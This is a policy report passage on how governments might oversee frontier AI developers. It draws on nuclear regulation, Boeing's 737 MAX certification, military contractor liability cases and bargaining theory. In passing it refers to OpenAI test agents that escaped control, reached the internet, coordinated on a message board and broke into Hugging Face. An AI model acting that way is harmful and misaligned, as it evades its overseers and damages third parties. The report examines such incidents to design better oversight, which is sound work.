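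Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both are close enough to notice a problem early. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop an activity, while METR can only report what it has seen. Its staff therefore have a duty to look carefully and speak up, but it would be unfair to blame them for failing to stop a test they had no power to stop.

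Publishing is also too slow for some emergencies. In July, the agents reached the internet about three days before they broke into Hugging Face. A published report could hardly have helped in that time, even without redactions, but a phone call to somebody who could halt the test might have. Developers could give embedded evaluators a direct line to the board committee that the accord requires, and let them demand a pause of a day or two while the committee decides. A false alarm would then delay research briefly, which is far less harmful than an attack on a hospital.

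### When the government is the customer

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, but someone harmed by a military AI system might not be able to sue anyone, partly because of the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988.

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 when his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward and the water held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

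- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against other goals, such as combat performance, and that this choice belongs to the government. He added that suppliers facing lawsuits over such designs would raise their prices, so taxpayers would pay. Justice William Brennan objected that Congress had declined to give contractors protection from such lawsuits, and that judges should not invent it.

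These conditions are hard to apply to AI. Scalia wrote that if an official ordered a stock helicopter by model number, the government would have no real interest in which way the hatch opened, and the defence would not apply. A standard version of Claude or ChatGPT is much like that stock helicopter. A version that the Pentagon ordered with "minimal refusal rates" would be closer to the helicopter in Boyle, at least if the harm came from the model's failure to refuse.

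It is also hard to tell whether a model meets its specification. Suppose the Pentagon requires a model to identify 95% of vehicles correctly. In a test of 1,000 vehicles, the model could get 50 wrong and still pass. If such an error later kills somebody, the developer can argue that its product performed as the government had agreed.

The rule on warnings gives developers a good reason to disclose known faults. When Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he gave the kind of warning that would have helped protect Anthropic in court. But the rule covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A developer that never tests for a fault has nothing to report, so the defence works best if the government also requires thorough testing.

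### A misidentified target

Suppose a model labels vehicles in drone images. During a military exercise in the United States, it labels a civilian truck as a target, an officer accepts the label, and a missile kills the driver. A court would value the family's loss at $10 million.

Federal law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment. The family generally can't sue the officer personally. The likely results depend on who did what:

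| Who wrote the specification? | Who trained the model? | Who approved its use? | Could the developer have to pay? | Could the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, in detail | The developer, which met the specification and reported known faults | An officer who followed the rules | Probably not, because of *Boyle* | Probably not |
| The developer, which sold its standard model | The developer | An officer who followed the rules | Yes, if the model was defective | Probably not |
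| The Pentagon, in detail | The developer, which hid a known fault | An officer who followed the rules | Yes | Probably not |
| The Pentagon, in detail | Pentagon staff, who retrained the developer's model | An officer who followed the rules | Only if the original model caused the error | Probably not |
| The Pentagon, in detail | The developer, which met the specification and reported known faults | An officer who skipped a required check | Probably not, because of *Boyle* | Yes, if the check would have caught the error |

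The family is most likely to get nothing when everyone has done what the rules required. If the Pentagon chose an acceptable error rate, the developer met it and the officer followed the procedure, the law treats the death as the result of a policy choice. Retraining the model inside the Pentagon can also leave the family with nothing, because the developer can blame the changes and the government can call them a matter of judgment.

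If the driver had been a soldier on duty, a 1950 Supreme Court ruling would have barred his family from suing the government. They could have sued only the developer, just as Boyle's father could sue only the helicopter's manufacturer.

Compensation is even less likely if the accident happens on a battlefield abroad. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because US law bars claims over combat in wartime and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. A court that followed this ruling could change every "yes" in the table to "no", even for a developer that had hidden a fault. The United States eventually paid $61.8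 million for the victims' families under a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability, but few families have a government that can negotiate such a settlement for them.

A government can also promise to cover a supplier's losses. A 1958 US law lets the military do this for "unusually hazardous" risks that go beyond the supplier's insurance. If the family won $10 million from a developer that had sold its standard model and had $2 million of insurance, taxpayers would pay the other $8 million. The family would get its money, but the developer would have less reason to be careful. If *Boyle* protects the developer, the government pays nothing under such a promise, because the developer owes nothing. The Pentagon has redacted so much of its AI contracts that it is hard to tell whether any frontier developer has this protection.

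The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" strengthens the case for making the government pay. A ministry that doesn't want a supplier to limit how it uses a model should pay when it uses the model badly. OpenAI's position is different if, as it says, it runs the safety software and keeps its own staff involved, because it then has some power to notice and stop a mistake.

Congress could close the gap by having the government compensate civilian victims first, without making them prove who was at fault. The government could then recover the money from a developer that had hidden a defect. Nuclear law has a simpler rule, under which a plant's operator pays no matter who caused the accident. To apply that rule to military AI, Congress would have to decide whether a model's operator is the company that trained it or the unit that used it.

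## What have nuclear power and aviation shown about separating operation from oversight?

A company or public utility runs each nuclear reactor, a separate regulator checks the operator's work and can shut the reactor down, and the law settles in advance who compensates victims of an accident. Aviation works in a similar way, except that the American regulator leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Both systems have been in use for decades and have gone through several disasters.

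### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 the US Congress put nuclear technology under a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and barred private companies from using it commercially. It began allowing commercial use in 1954, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would lead in nuclear power.

The AEC then had to develop weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the AEC's successor, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these duties were incompatible within one agency. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby feared that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started.

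The conflict soon affected a permit decision. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan, and the AEC's outside safety advisers had doubts about it. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld their report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that supervised it. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking ceremony while his agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC then issued a conditional permit. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

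A more damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that melted fuel might escape the building around them, so public safety depended on pumping in water quickly if a pipe broke. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on this problem to a new type of reactor it wanted to develop.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission hid the results, even from the congressional committee, and hurried out interim rules. It later held 135 days of public hearings, which exposed disagreements among its own experts.

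Critics said the AEC was like a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry complained that licensing took too long, and after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could speed it up. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces the AEC's research and development half, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

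The split meant that officials in charge of developing nuclear power could no longer easily overrule the safety staff. An independent regulator has less reason to hide problems, but it can still fail to anticipate them. The split did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the emergency cooling started as designed, but operators misread what was happening and reduced the cooling to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted.

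The independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) depends partly on the president. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The next month he dismissed Chris Hanson, the first sitting commissioner fired by a president, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) explains that the rewrite is meant to make licensing faster and more consistent. Congress had also called for greater efficiency in a 2024 law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The push for speed has some merit, because a regulator is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for the power plants it approves, which gives it a reason to be slow. But a commissioner who can lose his job for displeasing the president has a reason to be lenient.

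### The operator stays responsible

Most countries with nuclear power have accepted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). It gives the licence holder "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety. The state must set up a regulator with enough authority, skill and money, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The regulator must be able to inspect plants and suspend or revoke their licences.

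The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) add that the licence holder can't delegate this responsibility. Designers, builders and contractors have duties of their own, but these don't reduce the operator's. An operator that never obtained a licence is still responsible. A branch of government that runs a plant must be independent of the branch that regulates it.

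The rule would be hard to apply to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's own network, because Anthropic trained the model but the Pentagon runs it. A licensing law could make the developer responsible for training and the Pentagon responsible for use, but it would have to do so before an accident.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident?

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of harm to the public among a plant's insurers, the whole industry and possibly taxpayers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that isn't enough, a court can add up to 5% to each share. The total comes to a little over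 $16 billion, and if the damage exceeds it, Congress decides whether to provide more.

| Damage to the public | The site's insurers pay | The owners pay, for each of 95 reactors | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | About $166 million | About $33.7 billion |

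Reactor owners pay equal shares toward compensating victims, the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, so the owner of the damaged reactor pays them no more than an owner who was not at fault. This weakens a careless owner's incentive to prevent accidents, although the owner of a damaged reactor also loses the reactor and has to clean up the site. But equal shares also give every owner a financial reason to worry about how the others run their plants.

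Victims of a nuclear accident can get money quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers had funds ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to those who left and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no fund to claim from and had to ask OpenAI for compensation.

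The weakness is the liability cap, which Congress set to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Victims of a very large accident would depend on future politicians for any compensation above the cap. Japanese law had no such cap, but the operator of the Fukushima plant couldn't pay what it owed victims, and the state took a controlling stake in the company in 2012.

### Fukushima and a regulator that did not regulate

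In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), formally had two overseers, a nuclear safety agency and a commission to double-check the agency's work. But *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, which Japan's parliament, the National Diet, received in 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

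The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency also knew TEPCO had done nothing about the danger, but gave it no specific instructions. Earlier, regulators had decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

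The inquiry called this regulatory capture and attributed it partly to a lack of expertise. Officials who knew less than the company let it apply safety measures voluntarily. They had also assured the public for years that the plants were safe, and a tough new rule would have undermined that assurance. Japan created a new regulator outside the economy ministry in September 2012.

Fukushima is strong evidence against relying on formal structure alone to keep oversight independent. But it doesn't show that separation is useless, because Japan had never fully separated the regulator from the ministry with an interest in nuclear power.

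### When a manufacturer's employees do the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but federal law lets it delegate some of that work (FAA, 2022). A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, whom it pays to check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have to hire thousands more engineers. Unlike the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, they can approve some of the work themselves.

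Boeing used such a unit for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The aircraft's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and regulatory capture at the FAA. The report draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and the FAA's official watchdog later found many of the same problems. This evidence helps answer any suspicion among Boeing's defenders that the Democratic majority's staff, who wrote the report, had political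 motives.

Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee called withholding the test result "inexcusable", although no rule required Boeing to disclose it.

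Some Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA also kept concerns inside the company. One raised a safety concern internally in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and the concern did not lead to adequate design changes. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

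The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegated unit's structure did not give its members enough independence. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so following the existing rules more strictly would not have fixed the main problems.

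Boeing later paid $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company that sells airliners, to settle two FAA cases. HSToday reports that both alleged undue pressure on members of the unit or interference with their work, in one case during an aircraft inspection.

### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which closes the gap that let Boeing keep the simulator result to itself. The FAA approves the people who join delegated units, and they may contact it directly. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the FAA can also impose larger penalties on a manufacturer that pressures unit members.

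Congress kept the system of delegation, so Boeing still pays the people who check its designs. Congress was probably right that the FAA couldn't do all the work alone, but delegation makes enforcement more important. In February 2022, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil penalties over the MAX.

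The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and its website lists two as still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to an existing aircraft, as happened with MCAS.

### Five conditions and how frontier AI meets them

These cases suggest that separating operation from oversight works when the regulator has independent funding, expertise equal to the operator's, access to information and the power to stop the operator, and when the law specifies who pays for damage. A few disasters show how oversight fails when one of these conditions is missing, but they can't prove that the conditions are enough.

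The NRC collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend, so a plant owner can't punish an inspector by withholding payment. Similar fees on AI developers could easily fund AI oversight. The $100 million a year that a draft House bill implies for CAISI, the federal testing centre, is about 0.1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spend on computing at 2026 rates. CAISI now depends on the government's annual budget, and the evaluators inside companies depend on those companies for access.

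Expertise is harder to acquire. The AEC had its own laboratories and test reactors, so American regulators started with people who had worked on the technology, but no US agency has trained a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a state can hire people who test such models well, but a regulator must also be able to judge a developer's explanation of why a test went wrong. Without that skill, it may end up like the Japanese officials who asked the operators to write their justification for them.

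Developers still control most of the information. The nuclear convention requires operators to report significant incidents promptly to the regulator, but no general federal rule required OpenAI to report each time it lost control of agents during testing. If an official had known about the agents' message board in late May, they could have asked why the tests were continuing. A reporting rule should therefore cover near misses and internal tests as well as accidents that harm customers.

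The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force a model off the market, but that power would not have stopped the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Under the 1954 nuclear law, a company needed permission before building a reactor and again before loading its fuel. A comparable AI regulator would have to approve the riskiest training runs and tests. Developers would find this much more intrusive than a review before release.

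The power to stop an operation is also of little use if the regulator doesn't use it in time. The House committee found that after the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and it was grounded worldwide only after the second crash. NBC Bay Area reports that the grounding lasted 20 months.

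No American law names a party that must pay for AI accidents, as Price-Anderson does for reactors. Congress could set up a similar pool, but it would have far fewer members. Raising $15 billion from five developers would require up to $3 billion from each, or about 6% of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026. The largest companies could probably afford this, and they would have more reason to care about one another's safety.

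It would be much harder to decide when the pool should pay. Investigators can trace a radiation leak to a plant, but a hacker may use a stolen model or an open-weight one from a company that never joined the pool. An AI fund would work best for accidents like OpenAI's, where the developer was running the agents itself.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI has no settled safety tests. Early reactors had few, and in 1956 the head of the AEC's safety advisers told Congress that deciding whether a risk was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". But engineers could calculate how much heat a core would produce, and the AEC could limit that heat when it became worried about emergency cooling. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control. Overseers' independence matters even more when they have to rely on judgment, because it is easier to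 put pressure on someone's judgment than to change a measurement.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative in fifty years. Developers change their models almost weekly, so an AI regulator would constantly have to judge how a new feature affects a product it has already approved, which the FAA failed to do with the MAX.

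The regulator could instead license the company and inspect its procedures, leaving most decisions about individual models to the company's own safety staff. That would be fast enough, but it would closely resemble the delegation that failed at Boeing. The staff would need at least the protections that Congress added in 2020, including direct contact with the regulator and heavy penalties for managers who pressured them. The regulator would also have to check some models itself, without telling the company in advance which ones.

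The third difference is that the government is an important customer for the models it reviews. Civil and military nuclear work are fairly clearly separated. The convention covers only civil power plants, and the United States develops its nuclear weapons in separate laboratories that contractors run for it. Frontier AI has no such separation, because companies use Mythos to fix their software and the NSA uses the same model to attack foreign networks.

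By the nuclear standard, the NSA's role in choosing which models need a review is a conflict of interest, because the agency uses the technology it helps to regulate. It might be lenient with a model it wants for its own operations, or stricter with one it would rather keep others from using. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but the test is secret, so outsiders would struggle to notice.

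The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, so excluding it would make the reviews worse. Congress could keep the NSA as an adviser but give the decision to a regulator that doesn't use the models. It could also require the regulator to give its reasons publicly when it rejects the NSA's advice.

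## Is mutual dependence between a government and a developer stable?

Nobody can punish both the US government and a frontier developer the way a regulator can punish a reactor owner or an aircraft manufacturer that ignores the rules. Courts can enforce some of their promises, but slowly. By the time two courts had ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved most of the work to other companies. A bargain between them therefore lasts mainly if each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

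### The cost of breaking terms

Economists study such bargains with repeated games, models in which the same parties repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Suppose a ministry and a developer decide every year whether to keep to their terms. Keeping them is worth C a year to the ministry. If the ministry breaks them, for instance by using a model in a way it promised not to, it gets a larger amount, T, that year. The developer then never cooperates again, and the ministry gets only its fallback, F, each year after that.

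Let d be the weight the ministry puts on next year compared with this one, so that with d = 0.9 a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today. Keeping the terms for good is worth C/(1 − d), and breaking them is worth T + dF/(1 − d). Keeping them is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − F).

With C = 10, T = 25 and F = 4, the ministry keeps its word only if it puts a weight of at least 15/21, or about 0.71, on next year. If a second developer releases a model that is nearly as good, F rises to 8 and the required weight rises to 15/17, or about 0.88. With a better outside option, the ministry fears a break less, so it has to be more patient to keep its word. Lining up several suppliers therefore protects the ministry but makes each bargain less stable.

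The weight also depends on how likely an official is to still be in office next year. An official who values next year at 95% of this year, but has only an 80% chance of keeping the job, has a weight of 0.76. That official would keep the terms when F is 4 and break them when F is 8. The bargain fails unless the official and the developer both pass this test, each with their own numbers.

Governments and companies often resume cooperation after a breach when they need each other, so the assumption that a breach ends cooperation for good is too harsh. Suppose instead that cooperation stops for a few years and then resumes. With the first set of numbers and a weight of 0.9, the ministry gains 15 at once by breaking the terms and loses 6 in each year without cooperation. Three such years add up to a loss of about 14.6 in present value, which is too small to deter it, while four add up to 18.6,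 which is enough. If F is 8, cooperation has to stop for 18 years to deter the ministry.

In practice, breaks between governments and developers have been short. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos within two months of the order to cut the company off. Reconciling quickly benefits both sides after a dispute, but expecting to reconcile gives them less reason to avoid one.

### What happens between companies

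Some of the best evidence that mutual dependence helps comes from car manufacturing. Gulati and Sytch (2007) surveyed two large US carmakers' relationships with their suppliers. They distinguished the two sides' total dependence, which corresponds to Emerson's cohesion, from the difference in how much each side depended on the other. The carmakers did better with suppliers when total dependence was high, partly because the two companies worked together more and exchanged better information.

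Carmakers did worse when their suppliers needed them more than they needed the suppliers. Gulati and Sytch had expected the opposite. An advantage for the supplier had no effect on the carmaker's performance, though they had expected it to do harm.

Piskorski and Casciaro offer an explanation based on the profits of American industries from 1977 to 1992. The stronger partner gets a larger share of what the two produce together, but the weaker one resents the unfairness and they do less business. If two equal partners produce 100, each gets 50. If one becomes stronger and takes 70%, but the total falls to 60, it gets only 42. The losses are greatest when the two depend heavily on each other.

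These studies suggest that a ministry has a selfish reason not to press its supplier too hard. It needs the developer's engineers to be frank about a model's faults, and they may stop being frank if the ministry uses every admission against them. But a government, unlike a carmaker, can investigate a supplier for fraud and ban its exports, so it may get its way even when the relationship is bad.

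### Hold-up after the money is spent

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why a good relationship between a buyer and a supplier can go bad. Before signing a contract, the buyer can often choose among many suppliers. Afterwards, the chosen supplier spends money on things that are useful mainly to that buyer, and the buyer reorganises its work around that supplier. Each then has few alternatives to the other, so competition no longer protects either side as it did at the start. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

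Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a secure data centre and a special model for a ministry, which has promised to pay $130 million. Nobody else would pay more than $40 million for them. Once the developer has spent the money, the ministry can say that its needs have changed and offer $50 million. The developer loses $50 million if it accepts and at least $60 million if it sells elsewhere, so it accepts. A developer that expects this will ask for the money in advance or refuse to build.

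A ministry also depends on its developer, because replacing a model can require a year of approvals and a lot of rebuilding. In March 2026, the Nigerian news site Premium Times asked whether OpenAI's limits on military use would last or the parties would gradually renegotiate them "once the systems are embedded and the switching costs have risen".

Each side in the Anthropic dispute could accuse the other of hold-up, but the accusation fits the Pentagon better. The Pentagon had cleared the company with its restrictions in place and later demanded that it drop them, while Anthropic was not asking for anything new. Still, Pentagon leaders were alarmed by their own dependence. *A Piece on the Board* (Jordamøn, 2026) quotes Emil Michael on the "whoa moment" when they realised how deeply Claude had penetrated military operations and what a refusal could mean in the next fight.

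In Williamson's standard case, a company is vulnerable because it has made investments that are useful only to one customer. Anthropic had invested little that was useful only to the military, so the Pentagon's threat to end its contract was weak. The supply-chain-risk designation instead threatened Anthropic's much larger business with other customers. A government ministry can pressure a company by threatening nearly anything the company has built in that country, including products the ministry never ordered.

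Williamson suggested long contracts, common ownership and "hostages", which are valuable things a party forfeits if it breaks its promise. A ministry could pay for two years of computing in advance. A developer could leave a copy of its weights with a third party, which would release it to the ministry only if the developer cut off service. But this would give spies another copy to steal, and the copy would soon be outdated.

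### When one side is about to grow stronger

Two sides may be unable to avoid a fight even when both would lose from it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions two states have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, because war is costly and risky. He gave two main reasons they might still fight. Each may hide how strong or determined it is, since bluffing can get it a better deal. Or they may find a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

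In early 2026, both sides had something to hide. Jordamøn thinks Anthropic believed it was too useful to lose. Hegseth stressed that he had other vendors, though his staff expected Claude to be difficult to replace. Neither side could easily know what the other would do at the deadline.

The trust problem is harder to solve, and it gets worse when power is shifting. Suppose a ministry and a developer divide 100 points of control each year for two years. If the ministry fights this year, it wins 70 points in each year, but each side loses 20 points from the fight. By next year, better models will have made the developer stronger, so a fight then would win the ministry only 30 points, and it would again lose 20. The developer could therefore avoid a fight next year by giving the ministry 10 points.

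| What happens | Ministry's total | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on a 65–35 split and keep to it | 130 | 70 |
| The ministry fights this year | 120 | 40 |
| The developer concedes everything this year, and they bargain again next year | 110 | 90 |

The ministry and the developer both prefer the agreed split to a fight. But the ministry knows that next year the developer would gain by offering it 10 points instead of the promised 65, so it does better by fighting now, even if the developer gives up everything this year. If power shifted more slowly, and the ministry could still win 50 points next year, waiting would be worth up to 130 points and it would have no reason to fight. Rapid AI progress therefore threatens such bargains even if both sides are sensible.

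Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. The "any lawful use" clause mattered to the Pentagon for a similar reason. If Anthropic had won two exceptions, every later supplier could have asked for its own.

In these models, the side that is growing stronger wants peace because it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states sometimes go to war even while weak, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War. The events of 2026 fit the theory better. The government made the threats, while Anthropic, whose AI models were improving fast, kept negotiating and offered to help the government switch to another developer.

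Anthropic was less clearly the rising side. Developers as a group gain power over governments as their models improve, but any one developer may lose its lead within months. In February 2026 Claude still had no publicly known rival on classified networks, but other models were on their way. If the Pentagon had expected its position to improve, it could have waited for a replacement before making its demand. Perhaps its leaders feared that they would become even more dependent on Claude in the meantime. They may also have lost patience after months of emails.

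### Does mutual dependence end in a takeover?

A company that can't trust a supplier sometimes buys it. Davis and Cobb (2009) explain in *Resource Dependence Theory* that General Motors depended on Fisher Body for car bodies because it could not get enough elsewhere, and Fisher depended on General Motors as its main customer. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926. Economists still argue about whether it did so because of hold-up, in which a supplier exploits a buyer's dependence to get better terms.

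Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Earlier scholars had treated mutual dependence and power imbalance together, but Casciaro and Piskorski separated them. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while a power imbalance made them less likely.

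Their explanation is that both kinds of dependence give the weaker company a reason to want a merger, but the stronger company can refuse. A much stronger company already gets good terms and would lose that advantage by merging. It has more reason to agree if it also badly needs the weaker company.

Even if mutual dependence makes mergers more likely, the American government and its frontier developers could come to need each other more without one absorbing the other. If mutual dependence doubled the yearly chance of a merger from 1% to 2%, 98 of every 100 pairs would still be separate a year later. Davis and Cobb also note that by the 1990s American companies were often splitting up and outsourcing work instead of buying their partners.

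A state can take over a developer by law, so the developer's refusal matters less than it would in a merger between companies. But a state that can ban a product or hold back a release has less reason to take over, because it already has much of what an owner would get, without having to pay. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public, about twice the Pentagon's annual budget.

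A takeover might also drive customers away. Rogan and Greve predicted in *Resource dependence dynamics* that when two organisations merge, their shared partners will tend to withdraw, depending on the alternatives those partners have. For example, a foreign bank that buys from an American company might not want to buy from the American government.

### The East India Company

Britain's East India Company shows how such a relationship can develop over a much longer period. By 1765 this private trading company had its own army and collected taxes in Bengal. The British state wanted a share of the money, and from 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. The Company needed its trading monopoly, which Parliament could end. Whenever the Company needed help or a new charter, Parliament took more control:

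| Year | What the Company needed | What Parliament took |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A £1.4 million loan | The right to name the first governor-general and his council, and to see letters about revenue and war |
| 1784 | Relief from its debts | Control over political and military decisions, through a government Board of Control |
| 1813 | A new charter | Most of its monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | A new charter | The rest of its trade |
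| 1853 | A new charter | The right to appoint some of its directors |

Under the 1784 arrangement, the Company ran India from day to day, but the Board could overrule it. In 1787 the government decided to send four regiments to India at the Company's expense, but the directors refused to pay once the danger of war with France had passed. The next year, Parliament passed an act declaring that the Board could make them pay.

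The British government and the East India Company shared control of British India for 74 years, through long wars and many changes of government. Parliament changed the terms mostly when it renewed the Company's charter, a procedure both sides had accepted, so the arrangement was fairly stable by this report's definition. But nearly all the changes favored the government, because the Company could not get a charter from anyone else. In 1858, after a major rebellion in India, Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown, despite the Company's petition against it.

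The takeover came when the Company had lost its trade and was weakest compared with the state. Casciaro and Piskorski's finding would suggest the opposite timing. The companies they studied had to agree to merge, whereas Parliament could take over the Company's army and officials by passing a law. A government that tried this with a developer could take the model weights, but the developer's researchers could leave more easily than the Company's soldiers could.

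### SpaceX in June 2025

On June 5, 2025, after Elon Musk had attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then taking crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

Both sides would have lost a great deal from a break. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to carry its astronauts, and SpaceX held government contracts worth billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed those contracts and found most too important to cancel. On August 1 a Dragon took another crew to the station. By May 2026 the Pentagon had also made a deal with SpaceX for its classified networks.

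This fits the repeated game with a low F on both sides. It is an easy test, though, because the two men were fighting about a bill and neither wanted to change the contracts. Neither had much to gain from a break, so T was also low. The quarrel also gave NASA and the Pentagon a reason to help SpaceX's competitors. If that help succeeds, the government's F will rise, and the next quarrel could end differently.

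### A security risk and a national champion

The Anthropic dispute was a harder test of stability because the Pentagon wanted different terms and had other suppliers. The terms Anthropic agreed to in July 2025 lasted only about seven months. OpenAI signed within hours, and Jordamøn argued in March that this showed how easily the state could swap one company for another. But replacing Claude took months, and the NSA kept Mythos.

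Anthropic also had a better fallback than the Pentagon may have expected. Jordamøn reports that after OpenAI announced its deal, US users uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Claude reached first place in Apple's and Google's app stores. Such protests tend to fade, and ChatGPT still had roughly 900 million weekly users. But losing a government customer is less of a threat to a company when consumers reward it for refusing.

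By November, part of the government wanted to help Anthropic sell more. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of November 15 that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies national champions to help them win foreign business from Chinese rivals. Howard Lutnick, whose June directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, was to announce the list. Within days of the report, the administration was defending the designation in the D.C. Circuit, and Michael was defending it on television.

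The plan is related to an existing export programme. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that programme's rules use "National Champion Enterprises" for certain foreign companies, so the plan's new title means something else. On November 16 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. The groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Three days later The Next Web still described the list of champions as a future step.

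The two policies can coexist because the Pentagon wants suppliers that accept its terms, while the Commerce Department wants foreign governments to buy American AI. They may still conflict, because the Pentagon helps to evaluate proposals for the export programme, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026). Foreign defence ministries might also hesitate to buy a product that the Pentagon has called a danger.

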